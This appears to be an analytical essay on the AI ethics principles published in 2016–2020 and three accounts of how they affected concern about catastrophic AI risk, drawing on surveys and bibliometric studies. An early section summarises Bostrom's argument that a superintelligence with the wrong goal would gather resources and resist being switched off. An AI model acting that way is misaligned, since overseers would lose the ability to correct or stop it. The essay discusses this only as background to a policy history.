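# The AI Ethics Principles of 2016–2020 and What They Did with Concern about Catastrophic AI Risk

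## How concern about AI turned into statements of principle

Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments, professional societies and international organisations published dozens of statements about how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Most are lists of values: AI systems should not discriminate, their makers should be able to explain what the systems do, and someone should be responsible for the harm they cause. Almost none had legal force. Shortly before this, newspapers had begun to cover a different worry, that machines far more capable than people might escape human control and cause a global disaster or even human extinction. It is an open question whether the principles weakened that worry, sustained it or left it unchanged.

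### What people feared

The worry drew on *Superintelligence* by Bostrom (2014), a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He considered what would happen if engineers built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He reasoned that such a system might improve its own design fast enough to leave every rival behind. He also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that one with the wrong goal would still have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve nearly any goal. In one chapter he asks whether doom is the default outcome, and the next is about "the control problem", his name for the task of keeping such a system within what its makers intended.

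Writers in this field use "catastrophic risk" for the risk of harm on the scale of a global disaster, and reserve "existential risk" for human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, which is less extreme than superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument spread quickly. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Bostrom told an interviewer that his ideas had gained ground at major technology companies. But Brundage complained in a 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that people constantly misdescribed both Bostrom's ideas and those of his endorsers. The physicist Stephen Hawking also voiced a fear of advanced AI in December 2014, when an interviewer asked about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full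 AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He reasoned, in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), that a fully developed AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate while slow biological evolution held people back.

A month later, on 2–4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, giving the concern an organised public statement. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice of 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, and the number later passed 8,000. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Musk, who had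 signed, announced $10 million on 15 January in grants for the research the letter called for.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for more research on making capable AI systems do what people want and on reaping the benefits of AI while avoiding unspecified "pitfalls". The short letter mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, and it asks for no law or code of conduct. Its wording was broad enough for both Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky to sign. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, like the Future of Life Institute, exists wholly or partly to reduce existential risk. The long list of famous names is therefore good evidence that the AI profession had accepted the risks of its work as a proper subject of research, but poor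 evidence that the signatories all feared catastrophe.

Others worried about systems already in use. The engineers' association IEEE had launched a global initiative on the ethics of AI in April 2016. Its chair, the roboticist Chatila (2017), opened his account in *IEEE Global Initiative Aims to Advance Ethical Design of AI* with current examples: algorithms that collect personal data without consent, robots that play on the emotions of vulnerable people, AI that evaluates people, and autonomous weapons already under discussion at the United Nations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of ethics guidelines from a research group at ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found similar fears prominent in the scientific literature and the press, including lost jobs, malicious use, biased decisions and systems for which nobody could be held accountable. They interpreted the expert committees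 that governments and international bodies were then appointing as a response to these fears.

The two sets of worries sometimes appeared together. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) listed in a single sentence the risks that critics of AI had raised, from algorithmic bias through unemployment to existential threats from superintelligence. They put the word "even" before the last item, which suggests they thought it was unlike the others.

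### What a principles document is

A principles document is a published, usually non-binding list of values or rules that an organisation says should govern AI. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), an early comparison of such texts, describes them as typically written item by item to express their proposers' values and attitudes. The category is broad. Schiff and colleagues' collection ranges from a one-page code of ethics to a government strategy of more than a hundred pages. They included government strategies because these contain substantial discussions of ethics.

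For example, the second of the seven principles Google published in June 2018 is to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". In its explanation, Google acknowledges that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple" and differs between cultures, and says it will "seek to avoid" unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender, income or religious belief.

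A Google engineer might try to apply the principle on unfair bias to a model that decides on loans. If a hundred people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve the first group at 1.5 times the rate of the second. If the engineer instead required 50 approvals in each group, the model would have to reject ten people in the first who would have repaid and accept ten in the second who would not. The engineer could choose either model and be following the principle in good faith, because it contains no measure of bias. It also leaves open how large a gap is tolerable, who decides, and what happens to a product that fails.

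Google's AI principles list four kinds of application that the company will not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. A red line is a use or property of AI that a document rules out without exception, and the weapons item comes close to being one. The item on technologies likely to cause overall harm does not, because Google adds that where there is a material risk of harm, it will proceed if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

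These statements of principle are a form of soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without legal force. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also includes private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct and certification programmes in this category. Governments cannot enforce such norms directly, but they can sometimes be enforced indirectly. Marchant's examples include insurers, scientific journals and funding agencies that make compliance a condition of coverage, publication or funding, and public authorities that act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a principle and ignores it may therefore run some legal risk, though of a different kind from the risk of breaking a statute on AI.

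Concern had led to voluntary rules in other fields too. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary limits for genetic engineering research. The Future of Life Institute had that precedent in mind when it chose the same conference centre for a meeting on AI in 2017. Marchant, a little playfully, dates the first soft law for AI to Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, published in 1942. South Korea's government began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007 but never posted a final version.

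Many of the AI documents came out of multistakeholder bodies, forums in which companies, governments, academics and civil society groups deliberate. Some of these bodies are permanent, such as the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Amazon started and which later admitted think tanks, professional societies and charities, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Others are set up for a single task. For its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, assembled more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, academia and civil society. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the Recommendation's background note. Officials then turned the group's output into a draft,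 which the member states adopted. Taking part in a forum like this gives an outside organisation a chance to influence the wording, but no vote on the final text.

### Why principles rather than rules

Any organisation can write principles without a legislature, a consultation period or a mandate, and can revise them when the technology changes. Principles can also apply across borders, which suits companies that sell everywhere. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, a Brookings article by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, also notes this flexibility, but reports that only about 30 per cent of the AI soft law programmes in their large database publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Principles were easy to adopt mainly because they required little commitment, even when they took a lot of work to write. The second draft of the IEEE's guidelines drew on more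 than 250 participants and ran to over 250 pages, but it was not binding.

Precise rules would also have needed technical standards that engineers had not yet agreed on. A food regulator can set a limit for a contaminant because laboratories agree on how to measure it; no comparable measure existed for fairness or transparency. Jobin and colleagues found that people were still debating which technical standards and practices ethical AI would require, and that guidelines using the same words, such as transparency, differed widely on what those words called for. The IEEE set out to write standards on subjects including algorithmic bias, transparency and the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. It had approved three such projects by December 2016, seven by March 2017 and fourteen by the time Marchant wrote in January 2019. The last of them was then due at the end of 2021, too late for an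 organisation that wanted to make a statement about AI in 2018.

Legislators were not ready to regulate AI either, and some did not want to. Musk wrote on Twitter in November 2017 that government should regulate AI and robotics as it regulates food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant thought this was out of reach for the time being because AI falls under many agencies, develops faster than rulemaking can follow (the "pacing problem") and poses uncertain risks, and because no government wants to slow its own industry during an international contest. He added that some of the risks fall outside every existing agency's authority, including biased algorithms, job losses and existential risks from future superintelligence.

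Governments' actions in 2018 support his view. In April a British House of Lords committee reported that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", after witnesses told it that detailed legislation could be out of date by the time it passed. It instead recommended a code of conduct for all sectors, which might in time become the basis for a statute. That month the European Commission published an AI strategy without new regulation, disappointing many members of the European Parliament, and promised draft guidelines by the end of the year. In both places, officials presented principles as a first step that might lead to law.

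Pressure from employees and reporters could make a statement of principles urgent, most plainly at Google. Its staff had demanded that the company withdraw from Project Maven, a military project to develop AI for assessing drone footage, and Digital Trends reported that Google agreed not to renew the contract. Google published its principles within days of the first reports of that decision. Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* described them as the company's answer to the internal conflict. That would also explain why a document mostly about objectives ends with a list of forbidden uses and a paragraph on the military work Google meant to continue.

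For most other documents the motive is harder to establish. Schiff and colleagues distinguished six motives, which can be mixed. An issuer may sincerely want to prevent harm. It may also hope to head off stricter laws, to protect itself from protest or boycott, or to win a place among the leaders. India's strategy, for example, listed the governments that had already published their own and concluded that India should "take the plunge". The worst motive is what critics call ethics washing, using ethical talk to look responsible while avoiding or delaying binding rules. Schiff and colleagues declined to accuse any particular organisation of this and admitted that they had no systematic method for telling stated motives from real ones. The circumstances are well documented, and in 2018 principles were the instrument available to organisations whatever their motives.

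### Twelve landmark documents

The twelve documents below recur throughout the debate. Research and professional organisations were among the earliest to publish, and the big intergovernmental texts came later, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly compilation of data on AI.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Type of body | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tenets | Partnership on AI | Multistakeholder body founded by companies | None; a statement of shared commitments |
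| December 2016 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | IEEE | Professional association | None; a draft for public comment |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Existential-risk organisation | None; conference participants agreed on the list |
| 2017 | AI Policy Principles | Information Technology Industry Council | Trade association | None; an industry statement |
| 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines | Conference convened under Japan's communications ministry | Government | None; a draft for international discussion |
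| April 2018 | Charter | OpenAI | AI laboratory | None; the laboratory's own pledge |
| April 2018 | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* | House of Lords select committee | Parliamentary committee | None; recommendations to government |
| June 2018 | AI principles | Google | Company | None; company policy |
| 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission | Expert group | None; voluntary guidance |
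| May 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | Intergovernmental organisation | Not binding; a political commitment |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Leaders of the G20 economies | Intergovernmental forum | Not binding; drawn from the OECD text |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO | Intergovernmental organisation | Not binding on member states |

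The last column does not show one difference between OECD recommendations and company principles. States that adopt an OECD recommendation take on no legal duty, but they make a political commitment and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes, are expected to follow through. A company can rewrite its principles at any time.

Several of these dates suggest a direct link between the fears of 2014 and 2015 and the lists that followed, but they don't show how the lists affected the concern. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter and, two years later, the Asilomar principles. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) gave one of its eight committee chapters to the safety of AGI and superintelligence. This sequence fits opposite explanations equally well. The lists may have weakened the concern, because people who wanted something done about AI saw that something now existed, officials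 and journalists treated the matter as being dealt with, and time and money went to what the lists emphasised, mostly fairness and transparency. They may instead have given it institutional support, because those who held it gained seats on committees, contacts in ministries and a published statement to cite when interest returned. Or they may have changed very little, with each camp carrying on as it would have done anyway. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the texts contain, what their drafters removed between versions, who took part, and whether anybody thought, spent or built differently afterwards.

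## Three accounts of what the principles did

According to the displacement account, the principles absorbed concern about catastrophic AI risk; according to the transmission account, they kept it alive; and according to the separate-tracks account, they barely affected it. Each account consists of several claims, and evidence can undermine one without affecting the others. Nobody at the time defended any of the accounts in quite this form, but the writers below held parts of them, usually while arguing about other subjects, such as regulation or the divisions within a research field.

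### Displacement

The displacement account depends on four claims:

1. By about 2016, a good many people outside the research community wanted something done about catastrophic risk from AI.
2. The principles documents dealt mostly with other matters, such as bias, explanation and responsibility.
3. Officials, journalists, funders or managers took the existence of the documents as a sign that someone was dealing with AI, including its worst risks.
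4. They therefore gave catastrophic risk less attention, money or law than they would have given it without the documents.

The idea that a document can satisfy people without meeting their demands comes from the literature on ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner observed that technology policymakers agreed something must be done but could not say what, and that "ethics" filled the gap as an easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

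Wagner's main example is the European Commission, which had promised AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. An ethical guideline that restates a right gives nobody a claim in court. The Commission had also hinted at stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, so Wagner thought the guidelines would become binding only after companies had broken them often and publicly enough. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious frameworks from decorative ones, including independent external oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, went further in The Intercept in December 2019, describing talk of "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley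 effort to avoid legally enforceable limits.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was growing but thought the reaction had gone too far, because critics had begun to equate ethics with ethics boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups, and so to dismiss moral philosophy along with them. Her warning matters here because bad faith in some companies is weak evidence of the motives of, for example, a professional society. Displacement doesn't require bad faith anyway, since a sincere document could reassure a minister as well as a cynical one, perhaps better.

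*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the most careful argument that the reassurance was unearned. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles, and reviewers had noticed how closely the lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt found that AI lacked four things that had helped principles work in medicine. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, while developers in a company owe that duty to shareholders. Second, medicine has long-standing norms of good conduct, which the profession revised after its worst failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Third, medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedent that translate a principle like "autonomy" into a decision about a particular patient. Fourth, a negligent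 doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working.

Without these, Mittelstadt argued, agreement on words like "fairness" hides disagreement about what fairness requires, and a developer can improve its reputation by signing up without taking on any burden. He warned of "false assurances", and noted that companies' commitments give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation.

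Neither Wagner nor Mittelstadt was writing about extinction. If they are right, the principles delayed regulation of AI in general, but it does not follow that the principles delayed protection against catastrophe. That conclusion is doubtful for 2018, when legislators were considering rules for existing uses of AI and, as Marchant observed, no agency had authority over risks from future superintelligence. A law passed that year would probably have been about data and discrimination, though it might still have created useful institutions. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and a licensing body set up for facial recognition could later have taken on more dangerous systems.

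The economist Anthony Downs described a different mechanism, the "issue-attention cycle," in 1972 with American environmental politics in mind. For some time, only specialists care about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, who expect a quick solution. As people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they lose interest, and the problem enters a long period of neglect with occasional revivals. In the case of AI, the interviews and open letter of 2014 and 2015 would be the alarm. The principles would be a way to avoid facing the costs, because they offered an immediate response at almost no expense, after which committees handled the subject as routine business.

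Downs's model supports the displacement account less than it seems to, because it predicts that public interest will fade whether or not anyone publishes principles. A fall in attention to catastrophic risk after 2016 would therefore not show that principles caused it. Downs also thought that the organisations and programmes people create during the alarm usually outlast it and still have some effect, which is close to the transmission account.

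The account's weakest claim is that anyone felt reassured about catastrophe in particular. Neither Wagner nor Mittelstadt names a minister or funder who turned down work on catastrophic risk because the principles existed, which would be good evidence. A member of the European Commission's expert group did complain, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, that the group's guidelines "ignore long-term risks", but that complaint is about the guidelines' content rather than their effect on readers.

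### Transmission

The transmission account starts with people who fear that AI may escape human control. They have few chances to tell a minister about it, and a seat on an AI ethics committee is one of them. The account also requires that immediate and distant problems overlap enough for work on one to help with the other, that the committees and contacts outlast the boom, and that people with this fear go back to them when interest in catastrophe revives.

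Several authors argued that concerns about near-term and long-term AI overlap. Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made an early public case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people need not choose between present and future threats from AI, because some actions address both. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Baum thought presentist and futurist societalists could cooperate on changing norms so that more AI researchers care about the social effects of their work, supporting technical research on safer designs, and backing policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI.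 Published principles are an obvious tool for changing those norms.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), calling the supposed disconnect between issues such as privacy and superhuman AI a mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so both papers came at least partly from organisations that study global catastrophe. That is decent evidence that some people worried about catastrophic AI risk wanted to bring that concern into the wider field of AI ethics. It is also a reason to read their optimism about common ground with some care, since they had the most to gain from it.

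Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels were part of the problem. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mark four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, biased algorithms in use today might entrench inequality for generations, so present-day technology can have distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this area, which they considered neglected.

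Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels produced false disputes. In 2016, Oren Etzioni argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and tractable the problem was at present.

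Their scheme makes a weakness in the transmission account easier to see. A committee that studies the lasting effects of today's algorithms has taken up a long-term concern in one sense, but not the concern about advanced systems and extreme outcomes that newspapers reported in 2014. If that earlier concern turned into a concern about lasting effects as it passed through committees, an optimist could call the change transmission and a pessimist could call it displacement.

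Stix and Maas (2021) describe the account's most detailed mechanism in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed a concept from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a rule or decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, a committee member worried about loan models that discriminate and another worried about systems that evade human control could both vote to require outside testing before release, without agreeing on which problem matters most. A principles document suits this kind of agreement well because its drafters list conclusions and mostly leave out the arguments.

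If principles don't state their reasons, those reasons can be lost. An official who reads years later that AI should be "safe and robust" cannot tell whether the drafters had in mind a crashed delivery robot or a global disaster. Stix and Maas warned that vague principles might bring the worst of both worlds. Stix had seen such a compromise up close as coordinator of the Commission's expert group. Mittelstadt had earlier made much the same point, with less sympathy, when he wrote that high-level compromise should not be confused with consensus.

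Vague texts may still be useful. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a proposal for auditing inside companies, accepts Mittelstadt's point that the industry lacks proven methods for applying principles, but recommends using them as a "North Star" until better standards exist. Auditors would take a company's declared principles, work out how a product might fail to meet them, and investigate before release. For a principle against unfair bias, that might mean comparing error rates between groups of users. The same procedure could serve a principle on keeping AI under human control. But auditors would look for what the principles list, so they would consider catastrophic risk only where the drafters had included it, and the company would be auditing itself.

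The most serious problem with the transmission account is that its supporting papers are mostly recommendations. They were published between 2016 and 2021, during the boom or just after it, and set out why the two communities should work together and what they might do. Showing that transmission happened would require tracing a particular clause, committee or contact from the boom to a later decision about catastrophic risk. Attention to that risk might also have returned because the technology improved, without help from institutions.

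### The opposite complaint

Many AI ethicists thought instead that concern about catastrophic risk diverted attention from present harms. In 2016 Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that worries about existential risk from AI were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Prunkl and Whittlestone). She and the legal scholar Ryan Calo made a similar complaint in Nature that year. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sets out the general form of this "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to improbable disasters takes them from people whom AI systems are already harming, who disproportionately belong to marginalised groups. Those people then have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative risk.

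This fear was reasonable in 2016. The harms were identifiable, the systems causing them were already on sale, and the famous names were talking about something else. Some on the long-term side gave further cause for resentment by suggesting that their problems were far more important than any near-term concern. Andrew Ng raised a different objection when he said he doesn't worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars." He doubted that anyone could work productively on the problem so early, and whether he was right doesn't depend on how much money is available.

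The distraction argument and the displacement account both depend on the premise that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. If the premise is true, both complaints could be correct about different years, with superintelligence crowding out discrimination in 2015 and discrimination crowding out superintelligence in 2018. If total attention to AI can grow, both are much weaker. The two also differ over which outcome would be regrettable. Crawford would have seen a shift from superintelligence to bias as a correction, and evidence about causes cannot settle whether she was right.

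The quarrel lasted, but it is smaller in the research literature than its reputation suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 1.48 per cent of the AI ethics papers they studied (roughly 26) as confronting AI safety outright, for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. They classified 0.34 per cent of the safety papers (roughly 6) as confronting ethics. They acknowledge that their collection may miss what people say on social media and online forums, and it also excludes newspaper columns such as Crawford's.

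### Separate tracks

The argument for separate tracks is that the two concerns belonged to different people, who met in different places and seldom worked together. The principles came out of AI ethics and, whatever they did there, had little means of reaching people who worked on catastrophe. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives a similar history. In its account, both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s. Safety focused at first on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and system safety, while ethics formed around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Ethics also gained prominent conferences of its own, AIES and FAccT.

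Two recent studies measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller collected over 102,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. They reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. By their count, a chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random.

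Roytburg and Miller's 83.1 per cent may exclude about half of the authors in their network. They sorted authors into pure safety, pure ethics and mixed, and 51 per cent of the regular authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) were mixed, meaning they had published something that touched both fields. The separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors fit exactly with the 83.1 per cent if the calculation covers only links between pure authors. On that reading, the 83.1 per cent describes people whose papers never matched a keyword from the other field, who are the least likely to collaborate across fields. The separation among them is still real, since random mixing would keep only about half of their collaborations inside one field.

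Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018, and 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engages with the other field and, separately, on how much it combines the concerns of both. They classed papers scoring below 3 on both scales as "disengaged", and 95.4 per cent of the papers fell into this group. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

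Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on how small changes to an image fool a classifier has no particular reason to discuss racial discrimination, yet it would be scored the same as a paper whose author had decided to ignore the critics. The figure does measure lack of contact, which is all the separate-tracks account requires. The scoring is also fairly rough. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand, and their first judgements agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons for the disputed scores and changed some of their own, so the higher figures probably overstate the model's reliability.

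Both studies also found common ground between the two fields, which share an interest in opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The fields overlap most directly on which values AI systems should have. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged to substantively connect the two, 44 per cent discussed how to anticipate catastrophe and whether others had framed it well.

Roytburg and Miller's study begins in 2020 and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's in 2018, so neither can show whether AI ethics and AI safety were already separate when the boom in principles began. This seriously limits their use for judging what the principles did. The boom might even have widened the gap by giving AI ethics its own vocabulary and public identity. "Safety" in these studies is also broader than concern about catastrophe, including a great deal of engineering work on making ordinary systems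 reliable.

The account is weakest where it extends from researchers to everyone else. Principles would have affected concern about catastrophe mainly through ministries, boardrooms and newspapers, where people can influence each other without writing papers together. The Asilomar principles and the IEEE's chapter on AGI also show more contact than the account implies, though such contact need not mean influence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share standards meetings and multistakeholder forums but talk past one another, each stating its priorities and avoiding the hard questions.

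### What each account predicts

The finished texts do little to distinguish the three accounts, because all three allow most documents to concentrate on fairness and transparency. Successive drafts are better evidence, since a deleted sentence about loss of control shows that the subject was raised and then removed. Membership records help only alongside evidence of what the members did. Changes in attention are the hardest to interpret, because interest in any alarming subject tends to fade and interest in AI as a whole was growing. Different accounts may also hold in different places, with displacement in one ministry and transmission in another.

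| Evidence | Displacement | Transmission | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Documents cover present harms and mention safety in words broad enough to seem to include catastrophe | A minority of documents name advanced AI or loss of control, and later ones reuse the wording | Ethics bodies write about present harms; existential-risk organisations write about advanced AI in documents of their own |
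| Drafts | Early versions mention catastrophic risk, and drafters cut or soften it to reach agreement | The mention survives, perhaps in milder words, or drafters add one | Drafters seldom raise the subject, so there is little to cut |
| Membership | People from existential-risk organisations have few seats, or other members overrule them | They have seats, influence the wording and use the same contacts later | They stay away, or attend without engaging with the other members |
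| Conduct | Companies cite their principles when resisting binding rules, and neglect work on catastrophic risk | Companies turn clauses into tests or limits that they later extend to dangerous capabilities | Work on catastrophic risk follows funders and technical progress, whatever the principles say |
| Attention | Interest in catastrophic risk falls as interest in ethics rises, and falls faster than ordinary fading would explain | Officials and experts stay interested even while press coverage falls | The two move independently, or both rise with interest in AI |
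| Later law | Laws follow the subjects of the principles, and rules on catastrophic risk arrive late, after some outside shock | Laws on advanced AI take definitions, clauses or institutions from the principles | Rules on catastrophic risk come from new people and new texts that owe the principles nothing |

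## What surveys of the documents found

By 2019 there were too many principles documents to judge the boom from a few famous examples, so several research groups collected them and coded their contents, attaching a label to each relevant passage. Sentences about explaining automated decisions and about disclosing what a company does with data might both get the label "transparency". The researchers then counted the documents in which each label occurred. These counts are the main evidence that the boom was mostly about fairness, transparency and accountability. They are weaker evidence about how the documents treated catastrophic risk, partly because most of the researchers had no label for it.

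### How the researchers found and coded the texts

No database of AI principles existed when Jobin and colleagues began, so they started with four web pages that listed such documents, two of which belonged to the Future of Life Institute. These pages gave them 27 documents. The researchers then ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" and went through the first 200 results of each, which added 28. Before searching, they logged out of their accounts and deleted cookies so that their own browsing would not skew the results. References in the documents they had already found led them to 17 more, and they found another 12 by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019, making 84.

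To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, concern AI or something close to it, such as robotics or automated decisions, and favour some course of action on moral grounds. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the researchers could read. The researchers left out laws, official technical standards and academic articles. One researcher tagged the texts with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the codes into eleven principles, drawing on the ethics literature.

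Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, extended the survey to 116 documents for a committee of the Council of Europe. They searched four existing lists, including their own earlier one, and then checked the websites of 45 companies that a computing magazine had ranked as the leaders in AI. Neither survey contains the OECD Recommendation or the G20 principles, because both appeared after the first search had closed and the second survey excluded intergovernmental organisations.

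*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), by a largely Brazilian team, examined 200 documents from 37 countries. The team merged two online inventories and searched the web for more documents. Ten researchers each read a share, and then one person went through all 200 to make the classification consistent. The team sorted the principles into 17 groups and recorded whether each document proposed binding rules and whether its concerns were short-term, long-term or both.

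*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, covered only 36 documents. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the group wanted a set small enough to compare in one chart, so they chose prominent texts about AI in general and left out those on single applications such as facial recognition. Fjeld's group found eight themes.

The largest of these collections, in *Mapping AI Ethics* by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, contains 436 documents. The team began with 730 mentioned in earlier surveys and lists, then removed any that they could not obtain, were not in English, were still in draft, were not about AI ethics, or made no recommendations. When three of the four annotators re-judged a tenth of the documents without seeing the first decisions, agreement was high (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The team used software to find which words occur together, rather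 than coding principles by hand.

### When the boom came and who wrote the documents

Jobin and colleagues list one document from 2011, one from 2014, two from 2015, six from 2016, 24 from 2017, 36 from 2018 and six from the first months of 2019, plus eight with no firm date. They state that 88 per cent came out after 2016, which is correct only if all eight undated documents did too, but most of the documents came out after 2016 even without those eight. Ienca and Vayena also found a peak in 2018 and a clear drop in 2019. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because they searched in February 2020 and relied heavily on lists maintained by other people, which may not have been up to date. Corrêa and colleagues date 129 of their 200 documents to 2017–2019, including 61 to 2018.

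The earliest documents predate the public alarm about superintelligence, so organisations did not need that alarm to write principles. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published its principles of robotics in April 2011, three years before Bostrom's book. Most of the documents, however, came two to four years after Hawking's interview and the open letter. The letter could have been a cause, but other causes could have taken over by then.

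Corrêa and colleagues suggest other causes for the boom. In 2016 reporters showed that COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal revealed that the firm had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. If these events set off the boom, it had little to do with the fears of 2014 and 2015, which would fit the separate-tracks account. But the researchers did not test their suggestion. The events of 2018 also came too late to explain the 34 documents that Jobin and colleagues date to 2017 or earlier, and an organisation publishing in 2018 had plenty of existing lists of principles to copy.

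Companies wrote fewer of the documents than talk of ethics washing might suggest. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, private companies issued 19 (22.6 per cent) and government agencies 18 (21.4 per cent). Including industry alliances raises the company total to 23 (27 per cent), and including intergovernmental bodies raises the government total to 26 (31 per cent). Research institutions issued nine, and non-profits and professional societies seven each. Of the 116 documents that Ienca and Vayena counted, 39 came from governments, 36 from companies and their alliances, 28 from academic bodies and 13 from non-governmental organisations. A motive peculiar to business, such as avoiding regulation, can therefore account directly for about a quarter to a third of the texts. It may indirectly account for more, because companies also sat on other bodies that wrote documents.

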